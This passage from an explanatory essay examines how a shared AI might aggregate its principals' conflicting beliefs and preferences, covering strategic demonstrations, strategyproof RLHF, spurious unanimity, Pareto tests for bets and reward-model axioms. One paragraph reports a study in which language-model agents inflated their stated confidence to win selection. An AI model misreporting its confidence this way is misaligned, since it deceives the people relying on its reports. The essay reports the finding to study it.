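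*Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains the result by the reward each party must receive for revealing what it knows. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party whether or not the deal goes through. The paper finds that without this assumption, efficient trade is possible in some natural cases. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) extends the discussion to negotiations over several issues, and gives international agreements on linked policies as one example. Money is central to most such negotiations, but states sharing an AI might find it hard to put a price on security.

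The result also depends on when the parties can refuse. If the bank and the airline had to commit before learning their own figures, they could agree on an efficient rule with payments that balance. This is a reason to settle the terms of a shared AI before anyone knows who will gain from it. But the parties would have to stay once they found out, so the agreement would still depend on commitment.

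### Learning from principals who want to influence the AI

An AI may learn people's goals from their behaviour rather than their reports. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose goals it has to infer. The person has good reason to teach it well, because the robot's objective is to achieve those goals. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the robot serves several people and each tries to steer it toward their own goals.

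A theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 applies to a robot that finds compromises by watching several people. Under some technical conditions, a method can give everybody a best way to behave that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it limits the result to two possibilities, lets one person choose from a menu, or draws lots between methods of those kinds. The robot's method is none of these, so somebody will sometimes gain by acting in a way that misrepresents what they want.

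In one experiment, a robot pools one demonstration from each of two people on a 5 × 6 grid and infers a single goal. An honest demonstration served the second person best when the two had similar tastes, but when their tastes conflicted, a computer program found a misleading demonstration that served the second person better than an honest one.

Exaggerating is simple when the robot aims for the average of what it sees. If Alice wants the robot to spend 10 minutes a day in the garden and Bob's demonstration shows 4, Alice should show 16. A follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proves that for a common family of learning methods a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration, so designers can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to keep people honest.

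The follow-up also proposes a remedy: learning from actions that have consequences of their own. For example, somebody who gardens for 16 minutes to impress the robot has to do that work. If people care enough about these direct consequences compared with what the robot does later, honesty becomes their best strategy under any method. In one voting example with three voters and three options, a voter has reason to be strategic in a third of the possible sets of preferences. That share falls to a ninth when voting for an option also brings its benefits directly and the voter cares about these as much as about the outcome.

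Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks.

The remedy seems much weaker for powerful systems. In the paper's grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only when the direct consequences of the demonstration mattered about 100 times as much as the robot's behaviour. A state demonstrating its preferences to an advanced AI would care far more about what the AI does for decades afterwards than about the demonstration's direct consequences.

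Honest demonstrations also leave out information that a compromise needs. Suppose Alice values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither would demonstrate it if they each chose their favorite.

### Strategic raters and AI delegates

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with one recent method for combining different people's preferences, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

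Making such a method fully proof against lying can reduce the average benefit to 1/k of the best possible or less, where k is the number of raters. This again follows from voting theory. If one of ten raters decides everything, for example, the other nine may get nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five raters value brevity at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the fifth rater claims 1,000 instead, the average jumps from 4 to 202, but the median is still 3. With enough raters and data, the method comes close to both removing the incentive to lie and achieving the best average result. The proof assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, so it doesn't cover cases where, for example, more speed means less safety. The median also doesn't reflect how badly an outlier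 like the airline would be hurt.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable result for random dictatorship, under which nobody gains by lying because a report doesn't affect who is drawn. They prove that its loss of total welfare has no upper limit when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. This pattern didn't occur in their four datasets, where the loss was limited. An AI shared by a few states might well face this pattern, since one state's survival could conflict with a small convenience for the others. Adding a floor for each principal would help that state but would also bring back the airline's reason to exaggerate.

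Principals may send AI agents to bargain for them, as in Krier's proposal, but these agents can misreport too. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which language-model agents state how confident they are in their answers, and a system selects the most confident agents. The experimenters fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, and changed only how the agent was rewarded. When the reward depended only on selection, stated confidence rose by about 22 percentage points compared with a neutral request, and 96% of the agents that could pass the selection cutoff by raising their stated confidence did so. Adding a reward based on the Brier score reduced the rise to 7 points, although 52% still crossed the cutoff.

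Scores of this kind work only when there is a right answer to compare with the report. An AI can eventually check what its principals said about the colour of a cake or the slipperiness of a lake, but it can't check in the same way how much the airline would mind policy A. An improvement constraint depends on that figure.

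## Whether agreement based on conflicting beliefs should count

Suppose Alice and Bob report their beliefs honestly and will keep any agreement they make. Both prefer the cake bet to an even split, so a unanimity constraint allows it. The control theorem also leads to the bet if they start with equal weights. But they want the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong about the cake. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued that this kind of agreement gives nobody else a reason to endorse the choice.

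### Spurious unanimity

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some most want the state to be open to the wider world and believe independence would open it. The others most want it to be isolated and believe independence would isolate it. If the two groups agreed on either the effect of independence or the goal, but not both, one group would prefer to stay. They all want to leave because their disagreement about facts cancels their disagreement about values.

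Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement based on conflicting beliefs spurious unanimity. In his example, from a 1997 text, a poor country could get a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that an old way of life, which they consider backward, will disappear. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Both want the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organization should not fund it on the basis of their agreement.

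He argues that a preference is not itself a reason. An outsider might be persuaded by the reasons behind it, which in decision theory are a person's probabilities and utilities. When the two groups' probabilities and utilities are opposed, an outsider who relies only on what the citizens think cannot choose between them. This does not mean that the bridge is a bad idea. The outsider may still decide that it is a good one, but only by siding with one group, and then the other group's agreement adds no support.

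In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people who disagree about even one probability, and who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, will agree spuriously about infinitely many choices. People can also agree spuriously about how to make decisions. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each think that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both groups welcome a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it. Principals could accept a voting rule for a shared AI on the same mistaken basis.

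Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists want only the second, but each group accepts the other effect to get its own. This part of his argument seems weaker because it would discredit many ordinary compromises. Most later work deals only with disagreements about facts.

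### Why a group cannot follow every agreement

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) dropped Harsanyi's assumption of shared probabilities but still required the group to act like one person, with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Under some technical conditions, a group that prefers whatever all its members prefer must then copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. An earlier version, Mongin (1993), shows that if the group must also side with anyone who has a preference when the others are indifferent, no group ranking can satisfy all the requirements unless the members already have the same utilities or the same probabilities.

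The cake example shows where the conflict comes from. Let p be the group's probability that the cake is red, and suppose the group's utility function weights Alice's utility at 0.6 and Bob's at 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 18 to the group, giving it to Bob is worth 12, and splitting it is worth 20.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets a red cake, Bob gets a green one | 27 | 27 | 18p + 12(1 − p) |
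| Bob gets a red cake, Alice gets a green one | 3 | 3 | 12p + 18(1 − p) |
| Alice gets a red cake, they split a green one | 29 | 18 | 18p + 20(1 − p) |
| They split a red cake, Alice gets a green one | 21 | 2 | 20p + 18(1 − p) |

Alice and Bob both prefer the policy in the top row to the one below it, and the group agrees only if p is above one half. They also both prefer the policy in the third row to the one in the fourth, and the group agrees only if p is below one half. No value of p satisfies both conditions. With equal weights, the group is indifferent between the top two policies, although Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the first and 3 from the second. If the robot can also draw lots, similar contradictions arise for all other weights unless one is zero, so the group has to ignore either Alice or Bob.

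Loosening expected utility theory doesn't necessarily help. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar impossibility for a much wider class of group preferences. But a group can avoid this impossibility if its goals may depend on the facts. Critch and Russell's AI avoids it this way because its imaginary coin ties each principal's goals to that principal's beliefs, so the AI can respect every unanimous preference, including the spurious ones.

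### Averaging beliefs and goals separately

According to Mongin, most writers on the problem would rather give up the full Pareto condition than the group's rationality. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, defend a restricted version of the condition. They imagine two gentlemen about to fight a duel. For each, winning is worth 1, not fighting is worth 0, and dying is worth −5. Both want to fight if each thinks his own chance of winning is above five sixths, in which case at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues say that society shouldn't cite the men's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't say that society should forbid it.

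Under their condition, the group must be indifferent between two options if all its members are indifferent and agree on the probabilities of each option's results. This covers a coin toss for the cake but not a bet on its colour. They prove that a group which acts like one person satisfies the condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition doesn't mention averaging beliefs. With equal weights, a robot that followed this rule would think red and green equally likely. It would value the bet at 15 and an even split at 20, so it would split the cake.

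However, averaging can lose information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, and each sees only their own ball. 5% of the balls are white and the rest are black. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total, meaning none or two. Anyone who drew a white ball answers 5%. If both answer 5%, the average is 5%, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

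Mongin uses the urn example to reject a rule he had himself considered, which would count unanimity only when people agree about both probabilities and values. The example depends on the two people not hearing each other's answers, because if they did, each would realize that the other had also drawn a white ball. Principals avoid this problem if they pool what they know before the AI starts, as Critch and Russell's theorem assumes they do.

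Dietrich also objects to the 2004 condition because people can share a belief for conflicting reasons, which makes their agreement indirectly spurious. For example, voters may all think that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy, some because they trust the government's advisers and think the advisers said so, and others because they distrust the advisers and think the advisers denied it. Dietrich therefore proposes a weaker condition, which applies only when people agree on the probability of everything.

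The other objection concerns new evidence. In Dietrich's version of the duel, a cautious man values winning at 1 and dying at −5, while a reckless man values winning at 1 and dying at 0. The cautious man wins if he is stronger, and the reckless man wins if he is stronger or if the two are equally strong and he has a better weapon.

| | Cautious man stronger | Reckless man stronger | Reckless man has a better weapon |
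|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man's probabilities | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Reckless man's probabilities | 15% | 15% | 70% |

Both then learn that the reckless man doesn't have a better weapon. The next table shows the group's probability that the cautious man wins and the value the group assigns to the duel, with not fighting worth 0.

| How the group forms its beliefs | Chance before | Chance after | Value before | Value after |
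|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the men's new beliefs | 50% | 72% | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Updates its own earlier average | 50% | 83% | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Uses a geometric average | 51% | 80% | −0.74 | 0.01 |

If the group averages the men's beliefs again after the news, it rejects the duel, even though its own earlier beliefs, updated by Bayes' rule, would favour it. Such a group cannot stick to its plans, and others can exploit it with a series of bets. A geometric average avoids this inconsistency because it gives the same result whether the group averages before or after the news. With two people and equal weights, the group multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Dietrich proves that, among rules that satisfy his weak Pareto condition and never jump in response to tiny changes in people's preferences, only those that combine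 utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a geometric average always update consistently.

The geometric average also has problems. If one principal with a positive weight gives an event a probability of zero, the group does too, so the confident principal on the frozen lake would make the AI certain that moves can't fail. The result also depends on how finely the principals divide up the possibilities. With equal weights, the geometric average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs gives red a 50% chance. Suppose they then distinguish light green from dark green, and Alice gives these shades 9% and 1% while Bob gives them 10% and 80%. The group's probability of red rises to 62%, although neither of them has changed their mind about red. Dietrich accepts that ordinary averages don't have this defect, but replies that people's probabilities often change when they start to think in finer detail.

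A shared AI may not need the geometric average, because it can take an ordinary average of its principals' priors once, at the start, and then update that average by Bayes' rule. In the duel, the cautious man had thought it 90% likely that there was no better weapon, and the reckless man 30%, so learning that there was none triples the weight of the cautious man's beliefs relative to the reckless man's. The control theorem shifts priorities by the same ratio, but it also gives the better predictor more influence over the AI's goals. Averaging priors gives him more influence only over the AI's forecasts. This seems a better design for principals who want the AI to learn which of them is right without rewarding that person at the other's expense. The inconsistency would return if the principals could later restate their beliefs and have the AI average them again.

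### Two tests for a proposed deal

Averaging gives an AI a complete ranking of its options, but other economists have asked only whether a particular change is a real improvement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In the first, two people who each have an apple and a banana swap fruit because one prefers apples and the other prefers bananas. In the second, two people each bet a dollar on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year, because one thinks the chance is two-thirds and the other thinks it is one-third. The two trades are mathematically the same, but at least one of the bettors must be wrong about the probability, while nobody can be wrong about which fruit they prefer.

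Under the no-betting Pareto test, a change is an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs. They must also all prefer it under some single set of probabilities, even if none of them believes those probabilities.

In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) propose a stricter test called unanimity Pareto. Everyone affected must prefer the change and must think, judging by their own beliefs, that all the others gain from it too. They imagine a father who asks his daughter whether she is making a trade in good faith or taking advantage of the other person's mistake. Any deal that passes this test also passes the no-betting test, because any one person's beliefs justify the deal for everybody.

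A start-up deal shows how the no-betting and unanimity tests differ. An entrepreneur thinks her company has a 90% chance of success, and an investor thinks it has a 30% chance. The investor puts in $1 million and gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds, so the deal is worthwhile for him if the chance of success is above 18%. If the entrepreneur has nothing to lose, the deal passes both tests. But suppose she has to work 16 hours a day for three years, which she would do only if the chance of success were above 50%. At her estimate of 90%, the deal is still worthwhile for both of them, so it passes the no-betting test. It fails the unanimity test because the investor, who puts the chance at 30%, thinks she is making a mistake.

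The cake bet fails both tests. Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if that chance is below one third, so no shared belief would lead both to prefer the bet. It fails the unanimity test because, by Alice's beliefs, Bob can expect only 0.1 × 30 = 3 from the bet, compared with 20 from the split, and by Bob's beliefs the same is true of Alice.

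Gilboa and colleagues' main theorem shows that the shared belief required by the no-betting test exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the change raises their weighted total utility in at least one possible state of the world. Alice and Bob's bet fails this test because, with equal weights, their total utility is 30 if they bet and 40 if they split the cake, whatever the cake's colour.

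If the bet fails either test, it doesn't count as an improvement on the split, but that doesn't make the split better, since both Alice and Bob prefer the bet. An AI that relied on either test alone could not rank the two policies and would need another rule to choose between them.

The verdict also depends on what Alice and Bob would get without the bet. The table shows the tests' results if each of them would be certain of a given utility without it.

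| Utility each gets without the bet | Shared probabilities of red that justify the bet | No-betting test | Unanimity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Fails | Fails |
| 10 | 33% to 67% | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 17% to 83% | Passes | Fails |
| 2 | 7% to 93% | Passes | Passes |

A designer who compares the bet only with a poor baseline, such as having no robot, may therefore approve it even though an even split is available.

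The unanimity test can also block insurance. Suppose an old contract gives Bob the cake if it is red and Alice the cake if it is green. Each expects only 3 from the contract, and both would like to replace it with an even split, which removes all the risk. The change passes the no-betting test, because someone who thought the colours equally likely would value the contract at 15 for each of them and the split at 20. But the unanimity test rejects it, because by Alice's beliefs Bob would be giving up a gamble worth 27 for half a cake worth 20, and Bob thinks Alice would be making the same mistake.

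The no-betting test is easier to apply because a designer doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs. If the principals are willing to make the deal, a computer can quickly check from their utilities alone whether a suitable shared belief exists. The unanimity test also requires their beliefs, which they may have reason to misstate.

But the shared belief that would justify a bet may be one that nobody could take seriously. Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, describes two people who bet on what is inside a pillow. Both think there is a 10% chance that it is goose down, in which case they resell it and make $30 each. Otherwise the winner of the bet gains $10 and the loser loses $100. Alice is fairly sure the filling is polyester, Bob is fairly sure it is feather, and each expects to win. The bet passes the no-betting test because a 70% probability of goose down would justify it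 for both, even though no probability close to their actual estimate of 10% would.

Qu would allow only shared beliefs that keep whatever probabilities the parties already agree on, and the pillow bet then fails. Without this restriction, a designer could get the cake bet through by having the robot promise Alice and Bob a small prize each if the cake turned out to be blue. The belief that it was certainly blue would then justify the whole bet, even if both thought blue practically impossible. The drawback of Qu's test is that it again requires information about beliefs. Qu also warns that stricter tests, including unanimity Pareto, might depress economic activity by ruling out too many trades.

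A series of deals can pass the no-betting test even if their combined effect does not. Gayer and colleagues give an example with two people, each certain of a different state of the world. They first exchange a safe position for one that pays the first person 2 or −1 and the second −3 or 2, depending on the state. They then move to a position that pays the first person 4 or −4 and the second −4 or 4. For each step, there is a shared belief under which both people expect to gain. No such belief exists for the two steps combined, because one person ends up gaining exactly what the other loses. This can't happen if every step keeps the total wealth in each state unchanged. An AI that renegotiated its policy in small steps would therefore have to test the overall change as well, unless every step met that condition.

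### When people suspend judgement

Some spurious agreements disappear if Alice and Bob have a range of plausible probabilities instead of exact ones. In a common model, a person judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability they find plausible. If neither option passes this test against the other, they suspend judgement.

Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 90%, and Bob thinks it is between 10% and 60%. The bet is worth between 12 and 27 to each of them, compared with 20 for the split, so neither can say which is better. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) trace the usual impossibility to spurious unanimity, but their later work shows that a group can respect every unanimous preference and still give everyone some weight as long as the members' ranges overlap. The group's range must then lie inside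 the overlap, which is 40% to 60% for Alice and Bob. If Alice's range were 70% to 90% and Bob's 10% to 30%, the group would have to ignore one of them.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that a group should also take account of the judgments its members are unwilling to make. Under their new condition, if no member is prepared to call one option at least as good as another, the group may not do so either. This condition leads to a worse impossibility result than the usual Pareto condition.

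In their example, two politicians consider a reform that gives one of them 30 and the other −70, with world events determining which. The status quo gives both 0. Both politicians put the chance that events favour the first at between 20% and 80%, so each one's expected payoff from the reform ranges from −50 to 10, and neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. Under the new condition, the group cannot say so either. Yet the reform's payoffs total −40 whatever happens, so any group that weights the two politicians equally should prefer the status quo.

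The politicians' agreement is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs, because each relies on a different end of that range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group can meet the condition only if it follows one person's tastes or if everyone whose tastes it counts has the same single, exact prior.

Their remedy is to apply the condition only when everyone ranks the relevant outcomes the same way. Suppose the reform would instead give both politicians 30 in the good case and −70 in the bad case, so that it is worthwhile only if the good case is more than 70% likely. One politician thinks the chance is between 60% and 80%, and the other thinks between 20% and 30%. Neither will endorse the reform, and a group that settled on 80% would wrongly overrule them both. Kurata and Nakamura show that the group must not discard any combination of its members' plausible beliefs. If one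 politician could believe 60% and the other 30%, the group's range must include some probability between the two.

The same rules follow from a thought experiment close to the unanimity test, in which people compare options using each other's beliefs as well as their own. A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), studies suspended judgement when the odds are known.

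An AI that followed these rules would often be unable to rank two policies but would still have to act. It could judge each policy by its lowest expected utility across the group's range, a standard method that Kurata and Nakamura mention. For two principals with opposed interests, this method would usually favour an even split over a bet.

### The case for letting people bet

An AI that refuses the cake bet overrules both people it works for. Some theorists would object that probabilities and utilities are just two parts of a mathematical description of a person's choices, so Alice's wish to bet deserves the same respect as a taste for apples. Dietrich cites a 2018 paper by Sprumont as a defence of this view, and mentions the supporting technical difficulty that choices reveal a person's beliefs only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the facts in question. If Alice bets on a red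 cake, she may think red more likely, or she may enjoy red cake more. An AI that watches her choices could mistake a difference in taste for a difference in belief and forbid a good trade.

Gilboa and colleagues reply in the no-betting paper that people treat beliefs and tastes differently. They ask experts how likely something is and criticize each other for wishful thinking, but hardly anyone asks an expert what to like. This seems right, though it doesn't settle whether anyone should stop two adults from betting with their own cake. Gayer and colleagues are cautious about such interference, and prefer the no-betting test partly because it rejects fewer deals. They think restrictions are most justified for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. States and companies that share an AI would be in a similar position, because citizens and shareholders would bear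 the losses if their representatives bet on a mistaken belief.

The strongest practical reason to allow bets is that they can lead parties to share an AI instead of racing. Suppose two states value the benefits of AI as Alice and Bob value cake, and each is 90% sure that its own research approach would win a race. The winner would get 25 and the loser −5, so each state expects 22 from racing, and neither would accept an even split worth 20. But each would expect 27 from a shared AI that gave everything to the state with the better approach. Compared with a race, this bet leaves each state 5 better off whichever approach is better, so it passes both tests. If a designer rejected the bet because it failed when compared with an even split, the states might race instead.

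The states could also make a smaller bet. If the AI split the benefits 70% of the time and otherwise gave them all to the state with the better approach, that state would get 23 on average and the other would get 14. Each would expect about 22.1 in advance, just enough to make joining worthwhile. This bet also passes both tests against a race and protects the loser much better than betting everything. But the state with the better approach would get less than the 25 it could have won by racing, so it might try to leave once it learned the result.

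## Pareto and consensus requirements in language models

The tests for betting and spurious agreement require each principal's probabilities or utilities, which the developers of a language model usually don't have. They have raters' choices between pairs of answers instead, and must derive a single standard for the model from those choices.

### How pooled comparisons become one reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability

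1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))),

where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y scores 2 points more, it is 88%. Developers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

This procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people want different things, fitting the scores becomes a way of aggregating their preferences. All the comparisons go into one total, so a rater who supplies 200 counts twice as much as one who supplies 100. Pooling resembles a weighted sum in this respect, though often nobody has chosen the weights deliberately.

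But the total adds up errors in predicting choices, not utilities. If every answer can have its own score, the method ranks answers by Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can differ from ranking by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths.

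| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, because comparisons understate strong preferences. Raters in the first group prefer the long summary to the medium one by 3 points and choose it 95% of the time. Raters in the third group prefer the medium one by only 1 point but still choose it 73% of the time.

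The result also depends on which answers the developers show. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups disagree about two answers, and a third answer serves only as a comparison. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for a mixed population should maximize the average reward across groups, but show that nobody can learn that average from anonymous comparisons.

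### When the reward overrules everyone

Pooling respects unanimity as long as every answer has its own score. In practice, a reward model has to score answers that were not in its training data, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a fixed number and add up the results. They proved that a fitted linear reward can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

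The proof uses six answers, but four are enough to show the effect. Suppose the features are an answer's length in words and its accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Two thirds of the raters like long answers and value a point of accuracy as much as ten extra words. The other third dislike long answers and value a point of accuracy as much as one word fewer. Every rater compares all six pairs of the four answers and always picks the answer they value more. The last column gives the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices.

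| Answer | Words | Accuracy | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 300 | 90 | 1,200 | −210 | 1.348 |
| X | 200 | 90 | 1,100 | −110 | 1.079 |
| Y | 100 | 40 | 500 | −60 | 0.510 |
| Z | 95 | 41 | 505 | −54 | 0.502 |

Every rater prefers Z to Y, yet Y gets the higher reward. In the fitted reward, one point of accuracy is worth about 2.2 words, but Z is one point more accurate and five words worse on length. The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, where the answers differ by 100 words or more, and those pairs largely determine how the reward trades length against accuracy. Y and Z are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely affects the fit.

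Ge and colleagues' theorem covers essentially every convex loss function that developers would use to fit a linear reward, including the Bradley-Terry loss. These functions can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking when a linear reward could match it. Counting only which answer the majority prefers in each pair fixes this second problem, but no linear rule that uses only this information can guarantee that it will respect unanimity.

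The proposed replacement is leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers that a majority ranks below it. The rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that place one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it. Among these, it puts the answer with the highest possible Copeland score first, then does the same for second place, and so on.

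In the example, the rule ranks the answers W, X, Z, Y. This corrects the mistake about Y and Z, but it matches the larger group's ranking exactly and puts the smaller group's least favourite answer first. The rule enforces Pareto optimality as a strict constraint on the ranking, but this protects a minority no more than it protected the airline.

### How common the failure is

A more flexible reward model can still reverse a unanimous preference, as Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They construct sets of answers on which the fitted reward does this, both for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. The construction needs more answers as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a large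 reward model makes the mistake in practice.

Hollender and Kraiczy also find conditions that restore unanimity for linear rewards. The comparisons have to cover all directions in the space of features evenly, and the distance between the two answers has to be the same in every pair. The example breaks both conditions, since Y and Z are close together while W and Y are far apart. No real dataset meets the conditions exactly, but developers could come closer by choosing which pairs to show raters.

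Thousands of raters will rarely all agree, so a unanimity requirement may matter little for them. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when developers train on written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. Three principles will often agree. If the reward model violates the requirement when they do, it gives a higher score to an answer that is worse by every standard its developers wrote down.

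Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often linear rewards reverse a group's preferences. They used real data in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements about a political question, and fitted linear rewards to 500 such sets of rankings at a time. The standard method reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences.

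Their own method lets each answer's score deviate from the linear formula, keeps the deviations small, and penalizes the formula for every comparison it gets wrong. It reversed 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the other majority preferences. These figures are for the same rankings the rewards were fitted to, so the gain on new statements could be smaller. Unlike Ge and colleagues' rule, the method also works when no linear reward can satisfy every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues also report a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which is easy to correct and doesn't affect the theorem.

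### Protecting the worst-off group

Other methods change what the model maximizes. The table shows five objectives applied to the three groups who want different summaries, without the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model may choose the length at random.

| Objective | What the model maximizes | Result for the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | The groups' rewards, weighted by size | Short, long or any mix of the two |
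| Max-min | The reward of the group that gets least | Always medium |
| Nash welfare | The product of the groups' rewards | Two thirds medium, one sixth short, one sixth long |
| Nash learning | Its chance of winning a comparison with its toughest rival | Always medium |
| Average with floors | The average, with no group below its present reward | Whatever the model does now |

Only the last objective contains an improvement constraint. Max-min can make some groups worse off than they are under the present model, because it puts the worst-off group first. For example, if the present model always writes short summaries, max-min takes the second group from 4 to 1. Nash welfare would be a bargaining solution if each group's zero point were what it gets without a deal, but here the zero points are arbitrary.

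The floors have the opposite problem, because they keep the model at its present behaviour, whatever that is. Any change to the mix of the three lengths hurts some group, so every mix is Pareto-optimal. The floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose work better when a model makes many different choices, because a group that loses on one can gain on another. None of the five objectives gives anyone a veto, because the developers estimate each group's reward and never ask the group to accept the result.

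Max-min and Nash welfare also need information that comparisons don't contain. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to all of the third group's rewards would leave its choices unchanged. But the third group would then never be the worst off, so max-min would switch from always selecting medium summaries to never selecting them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this kind of dependence. Measuring each group's reward from a shared reference answer would also remove the arbitrary constant, but the developers would face the baseline problem again because they would have to choose the reference.

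Developers also need to know which choices came from the same person. If each rater makes only one comparison, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one evenly split between strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the kinds of raters and how common each is.

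Nash learning from human feedback is named after the Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. When preferences form a cycle, with majorities preferring one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, the policy mixes the answers. But if one answer beats each of the others, the model always gives that answer, even if 49% of raters dislike it.

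In the worst case, Nash learning comes closer to the best average than standard training does. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the shortfall by dividing the best possible average utility by the average that a trained model achieves. According to Halpern and colleagues, when raters are highly consistent, the worst-case ratio for standard reward fitting without the drift penalty is at least about twice the ratio for Nash learning. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower ratio than Nash learning.

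### The Habermas Machine

The rankings that Nasipuri and colleagues used come from the largest experiment on AI-written consensus, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a mediator at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

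Each participant first writes a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system treats the predictions as ballots and shows the participants the top few statements, which they rank themselves. They then write criticisms of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements for another vote. A round takes about 15 minutes.

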